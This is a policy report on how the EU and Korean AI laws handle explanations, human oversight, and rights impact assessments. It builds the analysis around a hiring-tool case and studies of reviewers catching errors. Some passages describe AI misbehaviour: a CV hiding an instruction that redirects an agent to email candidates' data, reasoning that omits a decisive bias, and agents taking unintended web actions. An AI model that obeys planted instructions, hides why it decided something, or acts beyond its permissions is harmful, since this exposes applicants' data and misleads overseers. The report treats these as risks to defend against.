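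Other evidence is more encouraging. METR reported in August 2025 that written reasoning was much more informative when the model needed several steps to use a hint, presumably because it had to work them out in writing. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026), by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its final answers. So written reasoning may be harder for a model to control than an explanation addressed to D. But deciding that a CV looks weak may not take several written steps, and the reasoning can still omit a bias.

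Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence about any current product. A can test its own tool in a similar way by scoring 500 applications, adding a two-year gap to each and scoring them again. If the gap turned 100 passes into rejections and the written reasons mentioned it in only 20 of them, the explanations would have omitted a decisive fact in 80% of those cases. C should then not send those explanations to applicants as the reasons for their rejection.

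### Whether testing would serve people better

Some researchers conclude from such problems that effort should go into testing rather than explanation. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably explain an individual result, and that thorough validation protects patients better.

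For most applicants this is probably right. Few people will ask C for an explanation, and fewer will know how to use it. If A tests the tool and removes an unfair penalty, everyone benefits, including people who never learn that software scored them. A plausible but false explanation could also persuade D to drop a good complaint.

But D cannot learn from testing whether the tool was wrong about her. In the earlier example, the redesigned tool passed its test even though it wrongly rejected 70 of 2,000 qualified people, and the test report does not distinguish those 70 from everyone else. Testing also finds only the problems that somebody thought to look for, and the breakdown of D's score revealed a possible problem that A might have missed.

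The comparison with medicine is also limited because a doctor and a patient generally want the same outcome, whereas C wants to fill a post cheaply and D wants a fair chance at it. D therefore has reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on C's assurance that the tool works well on average.

An explanation is more useful if someone must then reconsider the decision. When the GDPR allows a fully automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, D can demand that a person intervene and can contest the result. Korea's privacy law also lets her ask for a review of a fully automated decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives her a right to an explanation but not to a new decision, so she would need another law, such as equality law, to challenge the rejection.

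If A has a limited budget, it should probably spend most of it on testing and offer only explanations that it has checked against the tool's behaviour. Giving D a list of the facts the tool recorded about her would cost very little. If the list showed a test result of 55 and she had scored 75, she could point out the mistake without knowing how the model works.

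## Designing and staffing human oversight

If D tells employer C that the software misread her test result, someone at C must be able to reopen her file and change the decision. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires firm A to build a tool that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires C to assign suitable people to oversee it. For hiring tools, both duties start on 2 December 2027. The Korean AI Basic Act covers oversight in one short phrase. The Ministry interprets the duty as falling on A and its reseller B, although neither decides whether to hire D.

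### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the employer

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires A to design the tool, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after A has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. So A should not leave a known unfair penalty in the tool and rely on recruiters to correct it.

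A can build oversight measures into the tool where technically feasible, specify measures for C to carry out, or do both. A can leave the staffing to C, but not everything, because the tool itself must be fit for oversight and Article 9 ranks design above instructions. A would therefore struggle to justify selling a tool with no way to reverse a rejection.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. They must also enable the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The second and third columns give examples for a hiring tool.

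| What the overseer must be able to do | What A could build | What C could arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | A warning when the tool cannot read part of a CV | Training on the tool's known weaknesses |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | A screen that shows the application before the score | Enough time to form an opinion |
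| Interpret the output correctly | A margin of error beside each score | Reviewers who know the job |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that turns a rejection into an invitation | Permission to use it without asking a manager |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A control that holds all unsent letters | Someone on duty who may use it |

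The clause on automation bias is weak because a recruiter can be fully aware of the bias and still follow the system's score, and a vendor might add a warning banner and claim to comply.

A also has to decide what counts as a "safe state". This is easy for a hiring tool, because applications can wait. Switching off a system that runs a city's water pumps could be the most dangerous choice, so the safe state may be to keep the current flow and hand control to staff. The developer needs to settle this before the sale, because an operator will not have time to work it out during an emergency.

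### Two people for face recognition

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

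Suppose a stadium's system produces 200 false matches in a season, and each checker wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches they see. One checker would let 20 through. Two checkers who work independently would let through:

200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2

If the second checker sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, 11 false matches get through. Ten are copied, and one is the second checker's own mistake. This is why the word "separately" matters. Even with separate checks, more than 2 false matches will probably get through, because a close lookalike may fool both people.

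EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule if they consider it disproportionate. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a police officer on patrol may have no colleague available to check a match. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, which is worse than being turned away from a stadium. For searches of recorded footage, Article 26 still bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

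### Whom the employer puts in charge

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires C to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Omnibus softened the general AI literacy duty but not this one, so C must still train the recruiters who oversee the tool.

The Act does not define the four conditions. For a hiring tool, competence should include knowing what the vacant job involves, and training should cover the faults A found in testing. A reviewer has authority if she can invite D to an interview despite a low score. Support includes working hours set aside for the task and someone to call when the software behaves oddly.

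C may organise its own staff as it likes, but it must carry out the oversight measures A has specified and follow A's instructions. Much of C's duty therefore depends on how A writes the manual. If the manual requires an experienced recruiter to read every application before C rejects it, C must arrange that, whereas an instruction to "ensure appropriate human oversight" gives C very little to follow. A has a commercial reason to prefer the vague instruction, because many hours of recruiters' time make the tool look expensive. An authority that finds poor oversight at C should read A's manual too.

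According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume it is enough. A chart can identify reviewer 07 and her manager, but not how long she spent on D's application, which the log in the earlier example recorded as 25 seconds.

McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. This complaint is a little unfair, since Article 14 describes what the overseer must be able to do, but the Act does leave the choice of person to C. McClune adds that some companies now pay former senior employees as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These people may be highly competent, but a contractor whom C can dismiss at short notice may hesitate to overrule a tool that management likes.

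McClune also cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. C could have the same problem if a tired recruiter pastes applications into a chatbot. The log would record a human review even though a second AI system had done most of it.

### The Korean duty

Article 34(1)4 of the Korean Act requires operators, in Park's translation, "to assign human management and oversight of high-impact AI". The Ministry's guideline divides this into four items, all of which apply to both A and B:

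- standards for when people should intervene
- methods of intervention, including error detection and a "kill switch"
- regular inspections
- education and training

Baker Botts reports that, under the draft notice of September 2025, operators should be able to interrupt a system and roll it back to an earlier state. Training should cover the model's limits and whom to alert when something goes wrong.

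These items overlap substantially with Article 14, but the people concerned work for different companies. A's supervisor in Seoul can inspect the tool and perhaps switch it off, but only C can reverse its rejection of D. A hiring tool counts as high-impact only if no recruiter approves its decisions, so the Korean duty here can only mean watching the system or checking its decisions later.

Korean operators must publicly name contacts, including the people who supervise their high-impact AI, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). The EU has no such requirement. In Korea, D could therefore contact a supervisor, who could investigate a fault that affects many applicants even without being able to reopen D's case.

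### Approval, supervision or later review

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, an arrangement called "human-in-the-loop". In a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A third option is for a person to review decisions afterwards. Article 14 requires none of these arrangements, apart from the two-person check.

Park argues that approval suits decisions about people's rights and that supervision suits physical safety. A good reason for this distinction is that safety decisions often leave less time for approval. A job application can usually wait a day for a recruiter. But if a person took five seconds to approve each braking command, a train travelling at 108 kilometres an hour would cover another 150 metres before braking. It is safer to let the system brake and have someone ready to step in if it fails.

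How quickly a system must act and whether someone can undo the result seem better guides to when a person should review a decision than the type of risk alone. A planned change to a water plant's chemical dosing affects physical safety, but an engineer can approve it the day before. Blocking a suspicious payment affects the customer's rights, but a bank may have to do it within seconds and review the block soon afterwards.

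Later review works well only if C can still correct the decision. If a recruiter finds the mistake in D's file while the job is open, C can invite D. If the review happens a month after C has hired someone else, it may help future applicants but probably won't help D.

Park would also assign the two kinds of oversight to different companies. Deployers would approve decisions about rights, because they carry out those decisions, and developers would supervise safety systems so that they could act in an emergency. The role for deployers is convincing, but the role for developers is harder to accept, because a railway's control room staff can see the track and speak to the driver, while the developer may be in another country. The developer's main advantage is being able to notice the same fault on several railways. The EU's division, in which the developer builds the controls and the operator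 staffs them, seems more practical.

Park's proposals for amending the Act are close to this. They would remove the general duty of real-time oversight from the Act. Developers of safety-critical systems would still have to build the functions that make oversight possible, and each sector's own laws would protect the public in other respects.

### An arrangement for employer C

Suppose C receives 10,000 applications a year and wants a recruiter to spend three minutes on each:

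10,000 × 3 minutes = 30,000 minutes = 500 hours

This is less than a third of a full-time job. Two reviewers could share it at a little over an hour a day each, which is better than having one person read applications all day. Both should have filled similar jobs before, and neither should have a bonus tied to the money the tool saves.

Three minutes for every file is simple but not the best use of the time. In the earlier example the pass mark was 75, and rewording a CV could move the score by 8 points. The score therefore says little about applicants within 8 points of the pass mark, and they need more attention than the others. C could divide the time like this:

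| Files | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 8 points of the pass mark | 2,000 | 6 | 200 |
| Clear rejections | 6,600 | 2 | 220 |
| Sample of the 1,400 clear passes | 120 | 5 | 10 |
| Second opinions on difficult files | 300 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | | | 480 |

The remaining 20 hours would go to training, which is not much for two people, so C should probably plan for more hours. C needs to check only a few of the clear passes because it will interview those applicants anyway.

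The reviewer should first see the application and the job requirements, without the score, and note whether she would invite the person. The tool then shows its score and the facts it recorded. If the tool recorded D's test result as 55 but her certificate shows 75, the reviewer can correct the error. For a clear rejection, two minutes is enough to check a few fixed requirements and the recorded facts, but not to assess somebody's career. C could allow more time when the reviewer's first opinion conflicts with the tool's score.

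She also needs to be able to reverse the result herself. If confirming a rejection takes one click but reversing it takes a written report and a manager's signature, a busy reviewer will tend to confirm. C can avoid this by asking for one sentence of reasons for either decision. It should not set a target for how often reviewers agree with the tool.

One of the two reviewers should have the power to hold all rejection letters, and nobody should change the pass mark without her consent. C can decide in advance when she should hold the letters. For example, if reviewers normally reverse about 4 of every 200 clear rejections and the number rises to 12, she could hold the letters and contact A. If the cause looks like a risk to applicants' rights, Article 26 also requires C to suspend the tool and inform the authority.

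The plan is most likely to fail when C is busy. If 3,000 applications arrive in January, reviewing each for three minutes would take 150 hours, or 7.5 hours every working day. C would have to train extra reviewers beforehand or let applicants wait. Cutting the time to one minute per file would be easier, and the change would not appear on the organisational chart.

### Agents that act in many quick steps

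The tool described so far produces one score per applicant, whereas an AI agent carries out a whole task by taking a series of actions in other software. C's agent might open applications, request references, write to applicants and book interviews. If it takes 40 actions per application, that makes 400,000 actions a year. Approving each one in 10 seconds would take about 1,100 hours, more than twice the total time C has set aside for review, and few people would still be reading carefully after the first few hundred requests.

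김 reports that Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service described the same difficulty at the November seminar in Seoul. A check after the agent has finished may come too late to prevent harm, but requiring a person to approve every step leaves less reason to use an agent. Jeong proposed deciding beforehand which tasks a person must check before the agent acts and which the agent may handle alone. He also wanted records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, because an agent can make many decisions in a short time.

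One way to sort the tasks is to consider whether C can undo an action and whether it affects anyone outside the company.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read an application, draft a letter | The agent may act alone and logs the action |
| Book or move an interview | The agent may act alone, within set hours and a daily limit |
| Send a rejection, delete an application, send personal data to another company | A person approves first |
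| Change its own permissions or delete its logs | The agent has no access |

C's reviewers already check the rejections, so this adds only a modest number of approvals.

Approval has a further weakness with agents, because steps that look harmless can add up to harm. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the agent to collect other candidates' details and email them to an outside address. Opening files and writing a summary would look normal, and so would sending the email if it seemed to be an ordinary reply. A technical limit is safer here, because an agent that can send only approved templates to the applicant's own address cannot email other candidates' details to an outsider.

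The EU AI Act supports such limits in a recital, which helps to interpret the law but is not itself binding. Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that a high-risk system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*).

In Korea, Kim Hyun's bill of 25 June 2026 would make operators set an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. According to 안's summary, those risks include malfunctions as well as security breaches. This addresses the hidden instruction better than a general duty of oversight does. But A can only limit what its product can do, while C decides which mailbox and personnel files to connect. If the bill uses the Act's current definition of an operator, C would have no duty to choose those connections carefully. A separate bill of 21 July, from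 Chae Hyun-il and eleven others, would require public institutions to carry out a security review before using AI and to control its access to their systems. That bill would cover the organisation that makes the connections, but only in the public sector.

Article 14 fits agents in principle. It requires oversight to match a system's autonomy, so an agent that sends letters needs stronger controls than a tool that only suggests a score. But two of the five abilities work less well with agents. An overseer can disregard a score but can't take back an email that an applicant has already read. The usefulness of a stop button also depends on how fast the agent works. If the agent sends five emails a second and the overseer needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and react, it will send 100 emails before she stops it. A limit of 20 emails a minute would reduce that to about seven.

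Stopping an agent halfway can also cause problems. If the agent has rejected 60 of 200 applicants when someone presses the stop button, C needs a list of those 60 and a way to contact them. A safe state for an agent should therefore include a record of what it has and has not finished.

Article 14 leaves A to work out most of this, since it does not mention permissions, speed limits or approval before an action. It also covers only high-risk systems. If C buys an agent just to order office supplies and connects it to the same mailbox, Article 14 does not apply, even though the agent may be able to read every application there.

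## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Employer C could follow that staffing plan exactly and still not know whether its reviewers notice the tool's mistakes. Firm A has the same gap in its risk file, where it assumes that reviewers reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Researchers have tested people in similar jobs by deliberately giving them bad advice. Performance varies so much from task to task that no vendor can safely assume a figure.

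### Recruiters with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the study closest to C's situation. The researchers recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done a short task, such as adding up numbers, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

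One group decided without AI advice. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the last group had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected the grade.

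Participants followed the two AIs equally often, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed who got the job or loan. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

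Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these professionals were averse to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. For C, this label matters less than when reviewers disagree with a tool. They protect applicants only if they disagree when the tool is wrong, though frequent disagreement may make them look independent. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices. That goes slightly further than the data, in which personal preferences had about the same influence with an AI as without one.

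A University of Washington experiment found that people copied the AI's bias. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and memberships signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round, then received neutral, moderately biased or severely biased simulated advice in later rounds. Bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations. The equal qualifications may explain some of the copying, since participants had little besides the advice to help them choose between those candidates.

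### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments can measure errors more directly, because the right diagnosis is usually known. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

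| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, although they were doing their own job and could see the evidence. The simulated product failed in 12 of 40 cases, more often than most tools on sale, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital.

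Language models produce similar effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

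The trial shows that a training certificate is poor evidence that C's reviewers will resist bad advice. It doesn't prove that training is useless, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

Results from pathology are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. These 38 cases give an automation bias rate of 7%, although the 560 include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not change how often these mistakes occurred but seemed to make them larger.

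*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary practice that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's preparatory report. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is decent evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot. But nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial gives no estimate of how many the doctors would have caught.

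The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, which supports making it as easy for C's reviewers to reverse a rejection as to confirm one.

### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Seeing why the tool gave D a low score may not help a reviewer notice a bad reason. Several experiments have failed to find this benefit from explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had seen a misleading answer did no better after reading the model's step-by-step reasoning, though the estimates are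 too imprecise to show the size of the effect. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study also had explanations, produced with LIME, a method described earlier.

Other kinds of information seem to work better. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports an experiment in which people made fairer lending decisions when told that the model was biased. Adding explanations to this disclosure did not clearly improve fairness further. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result for explanations in parole decisions, but those explanations indicated whether the AI's bias was low or high, which is close to disclosing the bias.

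*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, supports the same conclusion. Three of the six cases again contained planted errors, this time in recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

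These results plausibly suggest that reviewers benefit more from knowing when to distrust a recommendation than from knowing how the model reached it. For A, that would mean putting a warning beside D's score when the tool could not read her certificate properly. But if the other models make the same mistake as the first, the traffic light will be green and the reviewer may trust the wrong answer even more.

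### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green thinks such results undermine the rules themselves. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, requiring oversight makes matters worse, because it lets an agency adopt a flawed system by promising that somebody will check it, and it shifts the blame from those who bought and built the system to the person checking it.

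D's case fits the argument well. If she complained, C could point out that reviewer 07 had confirmed her rejection. But the reviewer did not choose the tool, raise the cut-off score or set her own daily quota of files. In an interview quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*, Green notes that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly answers this criticism because it treats oversight as a defence against the risks that remain after A has improved the tool. Green's point still applies to A's 50% assumption, which made a tool with 140 wrongful rejections look acceptable.

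Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned human checks work. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead. The evidence requirement is easy to apply to a private employer like C, but public approval of each purchase of hiring software would be hard to arrange.

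Others want to keep human overseers but make their organisation responsible for results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into three layers in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. At C, a recruiter would correct individual decisions, a second group would look for patterns across thousands of decisions and change the tool or the working conditions, and compliance staff would enforce the legal duties. Gaube and colleagues judge the arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

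Testing reviewers seems a better answer than giving up on human review. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard bad advice, but it also mentions British child welfare workers who did correct an algorithm's errors. If people succeed at some tasks and fail at others, an organisation has to find out which kind its own task is.

### Why the reversal rate is not enough

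C's logs already show how often reviewers reverse the tool, so a manager may be tempted to use that number. Suppose they reverse 4 of every 200 rejections. The tool may have made exactly four mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught. It may also have made 40, of which they caught four. The logs would look the same:

reversals = wrongful rejections × catch rate + correct rejections × false-alarm rate

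A false alarm here is a correct rejection that a reviewer reverses. C knows the number on the left-hand side but none of the quantities on the right: how many rejections were wrongful, how many of those the reviewers caught, and how often they raised false alarms. A low reversal rate is therefore consistent with either an excellent tool or inattentive reviewers. A high rate doesn't prove that the review is good either, because all four reversals could be false alarms, for example if the reviewer favoured unqualified applicants from their old university.

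### Planting known errors

Airports have a way around this problem. Their software projects pictures of fictional weapons onto the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals whether the threat was real. C can test its reviewers in much the same way:

1. **Prepare the files.** Experienced recruiters outside the review team pick 200 applications from clearly qualified people, 100 from each of the two groups in A's tests. They change names and other identifying details.
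2. **Add the error.** A's tool attaches a rejection to each file, for a reason that resembles its real mistakes, such as a misread test result or a penalty for time out of work.
3. **Hide the files.** C mixes them into the ordinary work over a year. The reviewers know that C runs tests but not which files belong to them. One person outside the team keeps the list and makes sure that no planted file leads to a letter or takes up an interview slot.
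4. **Count both kinds of mistake.** C records how many planted errors the reviewers catch. The outside recruiters also reassess a sample of ordinary rejections, to find out how often reviewers reverse correct ones.
5. **Repeat the test.** C runs it again after a change to the tool or the staff, and includes the busiest weeks.

With 10,000 real applications a year, 200 planted files make up about 2% of the work. A much larger share would distort the test, because people find more errors when errors are common.

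For an AI agent, C should also plant unwanted actions and measure how long it takes anyone to notice them. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including submitting a false tip to a Philadelphia police site, which took two months to detect and report.

### What the result does to A's risk file

Suppose C's reviewers catch 60 of the 200 planted errors, or 30%. The 95% interval is:

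0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.06, or 24% to 36%

The redesigned tool wrongly rejects 140 of the 2,000 qualified people in A's test, and A's limit after review is 80.

| Catch rate | Wrongful rejections left | Within the limit of 80? |
|---|---|---|
| 24% (low end of the interval) | 106 | No |
| 30% (measured) | 98 | No |
| 36% (high end of the interval) | 90 | No |
| 43% (the minimum needed) | 80 | Yes |
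| 50% (A's assumption) | 70 | Yes |

So the system that passed on paper fails, and sampling error can't explain the failure. The reviewers would have to catch about 100 of the 200 planted files to show with similar confidence that their catch rate exceeds 43%.

The total can also hide a difference between groups. If the reviewers caught 40 of the 100 planted files in the first group and 20 in the second, the overall rate would still be 30%. But 36 wrongful rejections would remain in the first group and 64 in the second. The gap would be 2.8 percentage points, which exceeds A's other limit of 2 points.

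False alarms show whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which separates a person's *sensitivity* to errors from her general readiness to object. Suppose the reviewers reverse 20 of 400 correct rejections, or 5%. The standard formula uses z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve:

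sensitivity = z(0.30) − z(0.05) ≈ −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12

A reviewer who reversed 30% of all files at random would also catch 30% of the errors, but her sensitivity would be zero. C's reviewers have some skill. If C told them to object more readily, they would catch 43% of errors with the same sensitivity, at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. C would then invite roughly 330 more unsuitable people to interview each year from the 6,600 clear rejections in its plan. C might reasonably prefer a better screen or a better tool. At a 30% catch rate, A would meet its limit if it cut the tool's errors from 140 to 114.

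To find the cause of a poor result, C can hide the tool's recommendation in half of the planted files. If reviewers recognise 75% of the qualified applicants when it is hidden and 30% when it is shown, the recommendation is misleading them and A should change the screen. If they recognise 30% either way, C probably has the wrong reviewers or gives them too little time.

### Limits of the test

The calculation assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If the outside recruiters choose brilliant applicants with absurdly low scores, the test will overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of the airport method, recommends a large and representative library of threats for this reason, and also recommends pooling data before judging any one person. C would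 have little data too, since 50 planted files a quarter would give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. A quarterly figure can therefore reveal a large drop in performance but not a modest one, and C should not discipline a reviewer over a few missed files.

Performance also changes within a working day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for airport security research, cites a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. Reading CVs is different work, but C should still spread its planted files across the day.

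The test also lets C tell reviewers afterwards which errors they missed. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### What the laws and draft standards require

Neither the EU AI Act nor the Korean AI Basic Act requires anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. The rule on awareness of automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum performance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) expect this rule to be hard to enforce, and they argue that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

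Article 9 may indirectly require some measurement if A relies on human review to bring the risk within its limits.

In Korea, the guideline's items on human oversight do not include the share of errors that reviewers catch. A hiring tool is also not classified as high-impact if a recruiter approves every rejection, even if she would miss every error planted to test her.

For a tool like A's, the score a legal test should require follows from a limit A has already had to set. This answers the common objection that nobody knows what score to require. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and A's limit may be too generous, but the calculation at least shows what A is relying on.

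A more practical objection is that experiments take time and expertise. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast them with checklists, which take less effort but may approve oversight that doesn't work. They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. Reviewing 200 planted files at three minutes each takes C only ten hours. Preparing the files takes much longer, but A could do that once and supply the set to all its customers.

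Draft standards are moving towards testing. CEN's draft on human oversight, open for comment in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026, has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" next to the one on awareness. Spain's AESIA lists a "forced error" among the awareness measures in its non-binding guide to Article 14. A separate international draft, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), offers guidance only.

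CEN intends its standard mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A can therefore use the standard to test the screen on a panel of recruiters before the sale. Those recruiters will not work under C's deadlines or managers, so A also needs a contract that lets it plant files at C and see the results.

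## Assessing effects on people's rights and telling them that AI is used

Firm A can test its tool and the recruiters who use it, but it does not know which people each customer will screen, how often, or where a rejected applicant can complain. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers, though probably not Employer C, to work this out in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system.

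### Who has to assess

The amended article, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess every high-risk use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Other organisations, including ordinary banks and insurers, must assess AI systems they use to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

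If C makes furniture, it does not have to carry out an assessment under Article 27, but a city council that buys the same tool does. A wrongful rejection would deprive D of a job in either case. One defence of this distinction is that people often cannot avoid dealing with the state, and another is that the duty would otherwise fall on a great many small employers. But a tool that thousands of private companies use may reject far more people than any council does. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

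It is also unclear when an assessment is required. Read literally, the article makes the duty depend on what kind of organisation the deployer is, not on what it uses the AI for. A private hospital that uses AI to screen applicants for a receptionist's job might therefore have to carry out an assessment because it provides a public service, even though the hiring has little to do with patients.

C still has to consider D's rights under the GDPR, which requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. This specifically includes systematic, extensive profiling that leads to decisions with significant effects, a description that fits scoring job applicants well. The assessment should cover discrimination as well as privacy.

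### What the assessment contains

Suppose a city council uses A's tool for 10,000 applications a year. Article 27 lists six items.

| Required item | What the council might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | The tool scores each application, and a recruiter then decides whom to interview |
| Period and frequency of use | Every working day for three years |
| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, including disabled people and people returning from parental leave |
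| Specific risks of harm to them, using the provider's information | The tool may mark down gaps in employment, and A's tests found more wrongful rejections in one group |
| How it will carry out human oversight | Two trained reviewers, who can reverse any rejection |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Hold the rejection letters, reopen affected files, and answer complaints within a set time |

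The council can add to A's risk file on the third and fourth items. A may know that the tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified people in one group. If the council expects 500 qualified applicants from that group each year, it can expect about 20 wrongful rejections before review and ask whether its complaints office could find and correct them.

The list does not require the council to explain why it needs the tool, compare it with other ways of hiring, or conclude that the remaining harm is acceptable. The older data protection assessment is stricter in this respect. It must cover necessity and proportionality, and if a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

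The council must finish the assessment before it first uses the tool. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, or on one that A has already carried out. It must update the information when it considers that one of the six items has changed. For instance, raising the pass mark changes the risk of wrongful rejection. But the article doesn't require regular reviews, so a council that doesn't check its error rates may not notice that the information needs updating.

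The council then sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The council does not have to wait for approval, and the article does not require it to send the form to D. However, public authorities, unlike banks and insurers, must register their use of listed systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings. The public can read most of these entries, except those on policing, migration and border control.

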